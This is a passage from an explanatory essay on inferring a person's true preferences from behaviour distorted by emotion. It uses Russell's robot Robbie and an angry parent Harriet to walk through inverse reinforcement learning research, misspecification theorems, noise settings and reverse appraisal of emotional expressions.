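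Their learner would also need to change to handle anger. It treats the diner's weakness for nearby rewards as a fixed trait, so he is tempted whenever he is close to a donut. But Harriet's anger comes and goes while she stands in the same room with the same child.

### How ignoring an impulse could lead to harmful help

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, describes a person as having a quick, impulsive system and a slow, reflective one, each with its own reward function. In his example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive system gets a reward of 1 from the donut and 0 from the smoothie, while the reflective system gets −1 from the donut and 1 from the smoothie.

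The reflective system makes the choice, but it takes effort to overrule the impulsive one:

value of an option = reflective reward − ψ × impulsive reward given up

ψ (psi) is how much effort each unit of impulsive reward costs to give up. The donut is worth −1, since choosing it gives up nothing, and the kale is worth 1 − ψ. If ψ is 3, the kale is worth −2, so the dieter eats the donut. She would still order kale for tomorrow if her impulsive system cared little enough about tomorrow's rewards.

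Peysakhovich simulated dieters who walked around a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. Those who started far from the donut took a detour around it to reach the kale, and those who started near the donut ate it. A learner then observed 50 walks from every starting point and tried to infer what the dieters wanted. It was also given how strongly they discounted the future, which a real learner would have to find out.

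A learner that assumed the dieters were rational concluded that they liked donuts. Those who started near a donut ate it, and the learner could explain this only by giving the donut a positive reward. Peysakhovich points out that a machine with this belief, choosing between giving a dieter a donut and giving her nothing, would wrongly give her the donut, which is worth −1 to her reflective system. Robbie has to avoid this kind of wrong-sign error, though the harm from one donut is small.

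A learner with the right two-system model found that only the impulsive system liked donuts. Peysakhovich also tested learners whose model was slightly wrong. In one version of the model, the impulsive system acts as if it will control future choices. In the other, it takes into account that the reflective system will sometimes overrule it. A learner that assumed the second version still ranked the dieters' preferences correctly when they followed the first. But a learner that assumed the first version got the preferences wrong when the dieters followed the second, as the rational model had.

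The two-system formula can also describe Harriet if ψ depends on her anger. Suppose slapping Alice is worth −4 to her reflective system and 1 to her impulsive one. If ψ is 0 when she is calm and 4 when she is angry, slapping is worth −4 overall when she is calm and 0 when she is angry, as in the earlier calculation for a caring Harriet. In Peysakhovich's simulation, however, ψ stays the same.

The simulation used artificial dieters who followed the two-system model exactly, not data from real people. It showed that a learner with that model could understand them, which is much easier than understanding Harriet. Peysakhovich inferred the harm the mistaken learner would do from the preferences it learned, rather than letting it help the dieters and measuring the result. He also assumed that the reflective system's rewards are what a person really wants.

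### Changing motives in mice

Neuroscientists have built learners for animals whose motives change during an experiment. Much of this work uses recordings from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, in which mice moved freely through a maze overnight. The mice spent 90 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, even after they had learned where to find water, so a learner built on the assumption that they always wanted water would give the wrong explanation for most of their behaviour.

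Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assumed that a mouse's motives change gradually. Their learner describes each motive with a map that gives every place in the maze a reward. A "water" map might give a high reward at the water port, and a "home" map a high reward at the entrance. At any moment the mouse's overall reward for being in a place is:

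reward = water weight × reward on water map + home weight × reward on home map

The maps stay fixed, and the weights change as the mouse gets thirsty or tired. The researchers assumed that the weights change slowly compared with the mouse's individual decisions. The learner starts with random estimates of the maps and weights. It adjusts its estimates of the maps to fit the observed movements, then those of the weights, and repeats until neither changes much.

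In a simulation with known motives, the learner recovered both the maps and the changing weights from 160 short walks. When Ashwood and colleagues applied it to ten real mice that had been kept short of water, it found a water map and a home map. The researchers had not specified which places mattered to the mice.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a mouse switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of a switch depends on the current mode and on where the mouse is. For example, a mouse that has just drunk is more likely to start looking for something else. The rewards can also depend on where the mouse was a moment ago. This matters because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so the mouse gained little by staying there.

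The researchers trained the learner on 80 per cent of the recordings from the ten thirsty mice and tested its predictions on the rest. It worked best with three modes, which they named water, home and explore. In explore mode, when a mouse was already at the port, the learner assigned a reward of 1.0 to leaving and 0.4 to staying. The full model predicted the mice's behaviour better than both a model with one fixed reward function and simpler switching models.

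*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) introduced one of these simpler models, in which the chance of a switch doesn't depend on the mouse's location. Ke and colleagues also tested it in a simulation where they knew the true modes. It was less accurate at telling the modes apart, and its accuracy varied more between runs. Robbie would make the equivalent mistake if he assumed that Harriet loses her temper at random. He will recognise her anger more reliably if he assumes its probability depends on what has just happened to her.

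Neither approach fits anger exactly, because anger can rise suddenly and then fade gradually. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method that can infer either sudden switches or gradual changes. In mice hunting crickets, it found a few objectives that the animals switched between during each hunt. In mice learning a maze, it found rewards that changed as they learned. To model Harriet, a designer could use a switch for the start of her anger and a decay factor for its fading.

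All these learners were judged mainly by how well they predicted movements they had not been trained on. The example of the smoker shows why this is not enough. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides some evidence from outside the animals' movements. It inferred rewards from sequences of behaviours such as grooming and sniffing, and these rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signalling reward. This suggests the learner had found something real, but the correlation accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation.

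These methods find changing motives, but Robbie needs to know Harriet's real preference. When a thirsty mouse goes to the water port, its current motive matches its preference. If Robbie used a switching method on Harriet, though, he might find one mode in which slapping has a reward of 0 and another in which it has a reward of −4. He would need a further assumption to decide which of these was her real preference.

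### Why one act is seldom enough

In the worked example, Robbie already knew that anger adds 4 units to the value of a slap. If he doesn't know this, he has two unknowns, Harriet's preference and the effect of her anger, and he can infer only their sum from her behaviour when angry. If he has seen that Harriet slaps Alice half the time when she is angry, the sum must be 0, but many pairs of numbers add up to 0.

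| Value of slapping when calm | Effect of anger | Slaps when angry | Slaps when calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +4 | 50% | 1.8% |
| −1 | +1 | 50% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Observing Harriet on calm days would help Robbie choose between the rows, because her behaviour on those days would differ between them. More observations of her in a temper would not help. If she hardly ever slaps Alice when calm, the first row is right, and Robbie learns both her preference and the effect of her anger.

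He can do this even if he can't tell which slaps were angry, as long as he knows how likely anger is after different events. Let A be the chance that she slaps when angry and C the chance that she slaps when calm. If she slaps Alice on 25.9 per cent of provoked occasions and 2.76 per cent of unprovoked ones, then:

0.5 × A + 0.5 × C = 0.259

0.02 × A + 0.98 × C = 0.0276

The only solution is A = 0.5 and C = 0.018. But Robbie would need a lot of data, because without provocation Harriet slaps Alice only about one time in 36. He would do better to study common acts that also show how much she cares about Alice, such as helping with homework or speaking kindly to her.

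A learner can also use occasions when nothing happens as evidence. In the worked example, Robbie assigned a 21 per cent probability to Harriet being sadistic after an unprovoked slap. If he then sees three separate unprovoked occasions without a slap, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent. It falls this fast because the sadistic Harriet in the example would slap Alice on almost three calm occasions out of four. A cruel person who usually restrained herself would be much harder to detect.

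Robbie also has to account for emotion that persists across several acts in the same episode. Suppose Harriet slaps Alice twice during one quarrel. If he treats the slaps as separate pieces of evidence, he will put the probability of sadism at 10 per cent. But if she was angry for the first slap, she was almost certainly still angry for the second. If he treats her anger as the same throughout, he will put the probability at only 6 per cent. Two slaps on different days would be stronger evidence of sadism than two in one quarrel.

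Robbie must also assume that Harriet's preferences are more stable than her emotions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a reward function that can change over time can be ambiguous at every step. Robbie could explain each slap by supposing that Harriet became sadistic for a few seconds and then went back to caring about Alice. The paper's method looks for the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward function. Robbie can assume that Harriet's preferences stay the same from week to week and that her anger changes only as events and the passage of time would predict.

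Even then, some things remain unknown. Ashwood and colleagues point out that doubling the rewards on a map and halving the map's weight leaves the mouse's behaviour the same. Likewise, Robbie can't tell from behaviour alone whether Harriet's anger was at 8 and each unit added 0.5 to the value of a slap, or at 4 and each unit added 1. But he needs only the total effect of 4 to infer her preference.

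### A model tested on people's emotions

Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*, built a model to give robots theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. The model makes a similar distinction between people's emotions, beliefs and immediate goals, which can change within seconds or minutes, and their general preferences and personality, which change over months or years.

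Each of the fast-changing things has a value between −1 and 1, which for an emotion might run from very sad to very happy. At each step the model updates the value by adding up the influences on it, including part of its previous value, much as in the decay equation for Harriet's anger. The influences run in both directions. Someone who wants to go hiking will be sad to learn that it will rain, and her sadness may then make her expect even worse weather and lose interest in hiking.

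The paper also suggests how a robot could infer emotion from behaviour. The robot first predicts what a person will do from her beliefs and goals alone. If she does something else, the robot looks for an earlier event that might have caused an emotion and changed her beliefs or goals. Robbie should use this idea cautiously, because sadism could also explain why Harriet did something he didn't expect. Averaging over emotions keeps both explanations open.

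The researchers tested their model with an online survey of 15 people. The survey described 26 situations involving a planned outdoor activity and a weather forecast, and asked what the participants would believe, want and feel. They fitted the model to some of the answers and used it to predict others. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predictions and the answers, so lower numbers are better.

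| Version of the model | Beliefs | Goals | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.162 |
| No general preferences or background knowledge | 0.264 | 0.461 | 0.234 |
| Influences with fixed strengths | 0.314 | 0.593 | 0.223 |
| Same settings for everyone | 0.261 | 0.353 | 0.195 |

The full model did best on all three. Leaving out people's general preferences and background knowledge made its predictions of their emotions and goals noticeably worse. This supports the idea that a robot has to consider lasting preferences and passing emotions together. Using the same settings for everyone harmed the predictions less, so Robbie could reasonably start with a general model.

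An error of 0.162 for emotions means that the model's typical prediction was off by about 0.4, although Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad call its estimates precise. For comparison, "cloudy" and "sunny" were 0.5 apart on the scale they used for forecasts. They compared the full model only with cut-down versions of itself, so it is unclear how much better it is than a simple guess.

The survey used imagined situations and placed every emotion on a scale from sad to happy, so it could not distinguish anger from fear. More importantly for Robbie, the model predicted participants' emotions from general preferences they had reported to the researchers, so it did not have to infer anyone's preferences from what they did while emotional.

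Researchers could test directly whether modelling anger helps a learner infer preferences. They could make people angry in an experiment, show their choices to two learners, one with an anger term and one without, and check which learner better predicted the same people's choices on a calm day. The ultimatum game would suit this test because researchers could repeat the same low offer once people had calmed down. To treat the result as a test of preference inference, they would have to assume that the calm choices showed what people really wanted.

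## How inaccurate can the emotion model be and still help?

Robbie can only estimate how much anger changes what Harriet does, so his model of her will always be somewhat wrong. Russell's proposal is useful only if a rough estimate can prevent the worst errors.

### Getting the strength of anger wrong

Suppose Alice provokes Harriet on 20 separate days, and Harriet slaps her on 8 of them. As in the worked example, a calm slap is worth −4 to Harriet if she is caring and +1 if she is sadistic, anger actually adds 4 to that value, and Robbie starts out 99 per cent sure that she is caring. After each provocation, Harriet has a 50 per cent chance of being angry, regardless of what happened on the other days.

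Now suppose Robbie believes that anger adds only 2, half its true strength. He then expects a caring Harriet to slap Alice after a provocation with this probability:

0.5 × 0.119 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.069

For a sadistic Harriet it is:

0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.842

Each slap therefore multiplies the odds that she is sadistic by about 12.3, and each provocation she lets pass divides them by about 5.9. Robbie starts with odds of 1 to 99. The 8 slaps multiply these odds by more than 500 million, but the 12 provocations she lets pass divide them by more than 1.7 billion. He concludes that the probability she is sadistic is 0.3 per cent.

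The table gives his conclusion for other assumptions about anger and for two other sets of observations.

| What Robbie thinks anger adds | 8 slaps in 20 provocations | Only two slaps on record | 17 slaps in 20 provocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no emotion term) | over 99.9% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 85% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 4 (correct) | under 0.001% | 10% | over 99.9% |
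| 8 | under 0.001% | 3% | 69% |

A crude emotion term can keep Robbie from mistaking a caring Harriet for a sadist. Without the term, he is almost certain that she is sadistic. Half the true strength is enough to make him almost certain that she isn't, but a quarter is too little.

The same half-strength term fails if Robbie has a record of two slaps and nothing else. This could easily happen if, for example, his camera saved a recording only when somebody cried out. The provocations that Harriet let pass were the best evidence that she is caring, and without them he puts the probability that she is sadistic at 60 per cent. If he knows how the camera works, he should realise that every recording will show a slap whatever Harriet wants. He needs to find out how many times she was provoked in total.

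Robbie can also make too much allowance for anger. A sadistic Harriet would slap Alice about 17 times in 20 provocations, and a learner with the correct model would recognise that she is sadistic. If Robbie thinks anger is twice as strong as it is, he gives only a 69 per cent probability that she is sadistic. His mistake protects a caring Harriet from a false accusation, but it would harm a child with a cruel parent.

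Luck also affects these results. In 20 provocations, a caring Harriet would slap Alice about 5 times on average, and 8 times or more in about one series out of eight. Without an emotion term, Robbie's view of her can depend on one or two slaps. He would put the probability that she is sadistic at only 0.4 per cent after 5 slaps, but at 99 per cent after 7. With the half-strength term, it would take 10 slaps to mislead him this badly, and a caring Harriet would reach 10 in fewer than 2 series out of 100.

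### When noise is a good enough explanation

Part of this problem arose because Robbie considered only two possible Harriets. If his model had no emotion term but allowed slapping to have any value, he would infer a value of −0.4, at which a noisily rational person slaps Alice 40 per cent of the time. He would greatly underestimate how much Harriet dislikes slapping Alice, but he would get the sign right.

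Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes noisy rationality will correctly identify a person's best way of behaving if, in every situation, the acts she takes most often are the best ones for her. Otherwise, the learner has no such guarantee.

A caring Harriet meets the condition when Alice provokes her, because she holds back about three times out of four. She did not meet it in the earlier homework example, where she shouted 73 per cent of the times Robbie observed, although she would have preferred to speak calmly. An emotion model is therefore most useful when emotion usually leads people to act against their preferences.

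If Harriet's best option is unavailable, Robbie has to know which of the others she would prefer. Skalse and Abate showed that a learner that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to correctly rank all the ways a person could behave only if that person is noisily rational. The learner can have the wrong value for β, the person's reliability, but its other assumptions must be correct.

### The right kind of error at the wrong strength

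*Human irrationality* used simulated people to test whether a learner does better with a rough model of someone's irrationality than with a model of noisy rationality. It didn't use real people because they have a mixture of biases, and nobody knows their true reward functions well enough to check the learner's inferences.

The experiment used 20 small artificial worlds, each with ten places and two possible moves from each place. Each simulated person had one of 64 reward functions and one known bias. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic or pessimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. Others were unusually averse to losses, or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. A learner watched each person for up to 30 moves and used Bayes' rule to work out which of the 64 reward functions that person had.

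Learners that treated these people as noisily rational did so badly that some would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their prior. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes she considered both will conclude that the distant reward cannot be much better.

In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed noise. Learners that had the details of the bias wrong also did better than those that assumed noise. These learners assumed that a person gave steadily less weight to later rewards when she actually planned a fixed number of moves ahead and ignored everything beyond them, or the reverse.

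This agrees with the calculation for Harriet, in which a half-strength anger term was enough. It also suggests that Robbie's model might still help if he is wrong about how anger works, for example if he assumes that it makes slapping more attractive when it really makes Harriet forget the consequences. But the researchers swapped only two closely related forms of short-sightedness, whereas Robbie would be swapping opposites if he mistook anger for fear. Also, none of their simulated people had a bias that came and went with events.

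### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the preference?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. It also identifies conditions that guarantee the resulting error stays small.

Their worst case applies to acts that can vary continuously, such as how loudly someone speaks. For any model and any set of observations, one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the learner will infer. This person behaves unusually only at the exact points in the data. If Robbie recorded Harriet speaking at 61.3 and 64.8 decibels, the invented Harriet would be especially likely to speak at exactly those volumes, but not at 61.2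 or 64.9. The researchers consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their reassuring result is:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × difference between model and person

The difference is a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations she meets. The number c measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one set of preferences from another. Halving the difference halves the largest average squared error the formula allows.

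The result depends on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues explain that, roughly, it means someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should never switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding. Many models of behaviour seem to satisfy the assumption, but the researchers found a simple navigation problem that does not.

Strong emotion can also make Harriet's preferences hard to infer. Suppose anger added 12 units to the value of a slap instead of 4. After a provocation, a Harriet for whom slapping is worth −8 when calm would slap Alice 49 per cent of the time, and one for whom it is worth −4 would slap her 51 per cent of the time. Both slap her nearly every time they are angry and hardly ever when they are calm, so how often they slap her mostly depends on how often they are angry. If Robbie's model were wrong by two percentage points, he could think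 Harriet disliked slapping half or twice as much as she does. But he could still tell both of them from a sadistic Harriet, for whom slapping is worth +1 when calm and who would slap Alice 87 per cent of the time.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in three simulated grids, where people were either short-sighted or too confident that their moves would succeed. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the model. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, and a learner tried to infer the landing pad's location from the program's play. The learner's answers steadily improved as its model moved from nearly perfect play towards the way people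 really played. The researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model could make the answer badly wrong.

This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. The players' mistakes came from poor judgment of physics, and the same mistakes appeared in every game. But anger affects only some of Harriet's choices.

### What the theorems rule out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Let f be the learner's model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and g the way they really do. The core of their definition is that f tolerates the mismatch, to within an error of ε (epsilon), if:

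f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here R₂ is the person's true reward function and R₁ is one that would explain her behaviour if the learner's model were correct. The distance d is 0 if the two rank every way of behaving in the same order, and can be as high as 1. The full definition adds three conditions for special cases.

The researchers proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about either how strongly a person discounts the future or how likely her acts are to have particular results, its model does not meet this definition for any ε below 0.5, an error they call very large. These theorems cover noisy rationality and almost any other model in common use. They matter for Harriet because anger may change both her patience and her estimates of risk.

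An invented example shows how such a tiny mistake can matter. Suppose Robbie thinks that Harriet multiplies each reward by 0.90 for every step she has to wait. He considers a reward function that gives her an extra 900 units for entering a café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. He calculates that the two cancel out, because 0.90 × 1,000 is 900, so her behaviour gives him no reason to prefer her true reward function to this one. But if the real figure is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 and she loses 10 units overall, which could outweigh everything she actually likes about the café.

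In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct preferences. The later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed, but it does not show that a learner will choose a strange reward function when a simple one explains the behaviour equally well. A prior that favours simple preferences would give the café bonus very little weight. The researchers suggest that excluding strange reward functions might help, as long as designers do not also exclude the true one.

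They also proved that widely different reward functions can lead to almost identical behaviour. With β at 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 units will choose tea 50.2 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.8 per cent of the time. A tiny error in the model could therefore reverse the inferred preference. These two people count as opposites under the distance d because it doesn't measure how strongly they feel. Such a reversal hardly matters for avoiding the worst errors, since neither person would much mind getting the wrong drink.

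The two groups reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is usually false. Hong and colleagues also measure error by comparing the numbers in two reward functions, although doubling every number leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Even under their assumptions, their guarantee can be too weak to use. Suppose someone has two options and rewards of at most 1, and the learner assumes her discount factor is 0.98 when it is actually 0.99. The formula then limits the difference between model and person to 200, which rules out almost nothing. If the discount factors are 0.49 and 0.50 instead, the limit is about 0.16.

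Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relied on their guarantee where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it. The mathematics does not rule out a rough emotion model working well in practice, but designers would have to test the model to show that it does.

### Adjusting the amount of noise

A designer who has no emotion model could lower β, which assumes that people are less reliable. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that setting β too high does much more harm than setting it too low. Harriet's first slap shows why. The table assumes that Robbie has no emotion term.

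| β | Chance that a caring Harriet slaps Alice | Probability of sadism after one slap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 96% |

When β is high, Robbie thinks a caring Harriet would almost never make such a serious mistake, so a single slap convinces him she is sadistic. When β is low, he treats the slap as weak evidence. The researchers recommend guessing a low β when the right value is unknown.

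The researchers also tried to measure β by giving simulated people a known goal and choosing the β that best explained their mistakes. The learner then used that β to infer an unknown goal. When people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment, this worked better than setting β to 1. It did not help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. In a trial with seven real people, measuring β helped when they steered through a grid with slippery controls. It made little difference when they only chose between two routes, because they rarely made mistakes.

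Lowering β might prevent a hasty judgment about Harriet's slap, but it can't replace an emotion model, because no amount of noise would explain why Harriet shouts at Alice most of the time even though she would rather not. A low β also slows learning from what Harriet does when she is calm. Measuring β for anger by this method would be hard, because people would have to pursue a goal chosen by the researchers while they were really furious.

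### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader objection in an essay on the "easy goal inference problem". He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The machine would still have to work out what the person wants, and Christiano thinks nobody knows how it could do this in general.

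Christiano argues that a more accurate model of behaviour only makes a machine better at imitating people. To do better than they do, it also needs a model of their mistakes. Even if Robbie could predict every slap perfectly, he still wouldn't know whether to help Harriet slap Alice or help her stop, because his predictions would be equally accurate whichever of her acts he counted as mistakes. Christiano concludes that the error model is "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

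He also doubts that anyone can write such a model down. He argues that people aren't rational agents with a little noise added, and that a full description of how they depart from rationality would probably be as hard to write as a complete model of their behaviour. He makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people act fairly rationally and a simple account of their errors is roughly right. He thinks preference inference can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

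Russell's proposal can work with a less complete and less accurate model of human irrationality than Christiano demands. Robbie can avoid treating Harriet as a sadist without knowing exactly how much she dislikes slapping Alice. When his model gave anger only half its true strength, he still reached the right conclusion after 20 provocations. When anger added 12 units, he could not tell a value of −8 from one of −4, but he could tell that both were negative. A designer could concentrate on a few emotions and a few serious mistakes, and leave most of human irrationality out of the model.

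This reply works only when Robbie's decisions depend on the sign of a single preference. Many decisions require him to weigh one preference against another, and misjudging the size of one can then make a harmful option look beneficial overall, or the reverse. Suppose Harriet's caring factor C is really 1, so that Alice's well-being counts as much to her as her own, but Robbie estimates it at 0.3 because of some outbursts. He is planning a move to another city that would increase Harriet's own well-being by 5 units and reduce Alice's by 8.

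| Caring factor | Value of the move to Harriet |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 − 1 × 8 = −3 |
| 0.3 (Robbie's estimate) | 5 − 0.3 × 8 = +2.6 |

Robbie knows that Harriet cares about Alice, but he would still arrange a move that Harriet doesn't want. The more he does for her without asking, the more often he will face such decisions. A rudimentary model is therefore much more promising for a household assistant with a limited job than for a machine that runs large parts of people's lives. Even for the limited assistant, someone has to decide that Harriet's angry acts are the mistakes, because her behaviour alone doesn't show this.

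### How a learner becomes sure of something false

An inaccurate model is most dangerous when it also makes the robot certain. In a note in *Human Compatible*, Russell explains how Robbie, the robot in his paperclip example, settled on a value of 25 cents when the true value was 12.

A paperclip and a staple are together worth $1 to her. Robbie, who is sure that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents to her, offers her four paperclips for one staple. She sensibly refuses, because four paperclips are worth 48 cents to her and the staple is worth 88. But by Robbie's beliefs she must have made a mistake. If a paperclip is worth 25 cents, refusing costs her 25 cents. If it is worth 30, refusing costs her 50. Since people make small mistakes more often than large ones, he thinks 25 cents is more likely than 30.

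Each refusal strengthens this conclusion. If β is 1 for every 10 cents, a single refusal multiplies the odds that the value is 25 cents rather than 30 by about 11, and three refusals multiply them by nearly 1,500. Robbie never considers 12 cents because he gave it a probability of zero at the start, and evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

Russell suggests a wide prior as a remedy. If Robbie gives every possible exchange rate at least a small probability, her refusals will lead him towards the true one. In Harriet's case, a wide prior over the value of slapping would let him settle on −0.4 instead of choosing between −4 and +1.

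But a wide prior over preferences can't correct a wrong model of behaviour, so Robbie also needs a wide prior over the effect of anger. Suppose he thinks anger is equally likely to add 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 units, and applies Bayes' rule to every combination of preference and strength. After 8 slaps in 20 provocations, he puts the probability of sadism below 0.01 per cent. With only two slaps on record, he puts it at about 10 per cent, the same as if he had known the true strength. After 17 slaps in 20 provocations, he puts it at 91 per cent, so he can still recognise cruelty.

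Spreading his belief over different strengths of anger's effect works well for Robbie because the data can then correct him. A sadistic Harriet would be unlikely to let twelve provocations pass without a slap, and a caring Harriet whom anger hardly affects would be unlikely to slap eight times. The remaining explanation is that Harriet is caring and anger affects her strongly. Robbie did not need to know the strength in advance, but he did need to consider that anger might matter and to know when Alice had provoked her.

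### What asking can repair

Robbie gains by asking only while he has doubts, and Russell's proof of this shows exactly how much:

value of asking = probability that the plan is bad for her × average harm if it is

Suppose Robbie is deciding whether to let the deadline for Alice's scholarship application pass. If Harriet doesn't care about Alice, missing the deadline saves Harriet some trouble. If she does care, it leaves her 1,000 units worse off. If Robbie's model has no emotion term, then after 8 slaps in 20 provocations he puts the chance that she cares at only 0.0075 per cent. He calculates that asking her is worth less than 0.1 units, so he won't ask if he thinks the question would annoy her more than that.

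Even if he asks, he may not believe the answer. Suppose he thinks that a caring Harriet would tell him to apply 99 per cent of the time, and that a sadistic one would hide her feelings and tell him the same 10 per cent of the time. The answer "apply" divides the odds of sadism by 9.9. With a half-strength anger term and two recorded slaps, he was 60 per cent sure that she was sadistic, and her answer lowers that to 13 per cent. But if he had no emotion term and had watched all 20 provocations, he is still 99.9 per cent sure after hearing her answer and will attribute it to dishonesty.

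Giving Harriet a veto would stop this plan whatever Robbie believed. It would not correct his belief, so he might keep proposing things that a sadist would like.

Robbie should also choose his questions carefully. In the simulations with different values of β, when people behaved very erratically, the learner got more information from their choices between two options than from watching them act. Someone who can't control her temper during a quarrel may still choose sensibly between two plans for the next one if Robbie asks her once she is calm.

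## What does an emotional reaction reveal about what a person wants?

So far Robbie has mostly tried to correct for the effect of Harriet's anger on her behaviour. In Russell's homework example, the anger itself is evidence of what she wants, because she would hardly be furious about the homework if she did not care how Alice got on.

In appraisal theory, an event and a person's goals together produce an emotion. Someone who knows the event and sees the emotion can therefore work back to the goals, which de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People’s Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, call reverse appraisal. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* gives it as a formula:

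P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs, desires)

We can use Bayes' rule to infer what a person wants from an emotion, just as we can from an act. Suppose that when Alice refuses to do her homework, Harriet gets angry 50 per cent of the time if she wants Alice to do well, and 10 per cent of the time if she doesn't care. Seeing Harriet get angry at one refusal then multiplies the odds that she cares by 5, and seeing her stay calm divides them by 1.8.

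### From the strength of the anger to the importance of the goal

The simple trigger for anger multiplied importance by expectation and blame. Turned round, it gives:

importance = new anger / (expectation × blame)

Suppose Harriet holds Alice fully responsible for the unfinished homework, and her anger rises by 2 units. If Harriet was 80 per cent sure that Alice would do the homework, this implies that the homework's importance to her is 2.5. If she was only 20 per cent sure, it implies an importance of 10. A parent who has stopped expecting any homework may care a great deal about it but show little anger.

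When Robbie judges how much Harriet cares about an event, Robbie must also leave out anger from earlier events. Suppose Harriet comes home from work with her anger at 6. Ten minutes later it has faded to 4.7, and then Alice spills some milk and it rises to 6.7. The spill added 2 units. If Robbie attributed all 6.7 to the spill, Robbie would greatly overestimate how much Harriet cares about the milk.

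Some people also get angrier than others about everything. If Harriet's temper doubles all her reactions, Robbie will overestimate how much each thing matters to her, but the ratios between his estimates will still be right. He should compare her anger about homework with her anger about dirty dishes, not with another parent's anger about homework.

### The slap again

The earlier calculation for the slap assumed that a caring Harriet and a sadistic one were equally likely to be angry after a provocation. Suppose instead that the sadistic Harriet is indifferent to homework, so that Alice's refusal angers her only 10 per cent of the time. Robbie now sees that Harriet is angry and that she slaps Alice. The chance of seeing both is:

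caring: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

sadistic: 0.1 × 0.993 = 0.099

The probability that Harriet is sadistic falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. With these numbers, the whole episode, including the slap, is evidence that she cares about Alice.

A designer should be wary of this result, because a violent parent could offer the same argument as an excuse. The result also depends on what the anger is about. A cruel Harriet might not care about homework but be furious at being disobeyed. If disobedience made her angry half the time too, the probability of sadism would rise to 2 per cent.

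### Reading desires and expectations from a face

People readily make this kind of backward inference, at least about desires. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario in which a woman called Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. She then learns whether he is alive.

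The researchers made a photograph of Grace's reaction for each of the eight combinations. Her face was mainly positive if she got what she wanted and mainly negative if she did not. It also showed some surprise if she had expected a different outcome. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the photograph, learned what had happened to John and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was.

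People correctly inferred what Grace wanted in all eight cases, but they correctly inferred what she believed in only two, the ones where she got what she both wanted and expected. They made little use of the surprise in her face. For example, when Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe and then learned that he had died, people tended to think she had expected his death.

Adding a second photograph, of Grace's face while she was still waiting for news, solved the problem. Another 57 people, who saw both photographs, rated the correct combination highest in every case. If Grace looked unhappy while waiting and happy afterwards, she must have expected the wrong outcome. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, found a similar difficulty in 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression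 stayed the same from the expected outcome to the real one, the children worked out what she wanted but not consistently what she believed.

One look at Harriet's face may show Robbie that something has gone against her wishes, but not what she expected. To calculate importance, he needs to know her expectation, so he should watch her before and after she opens Alice's school bag.

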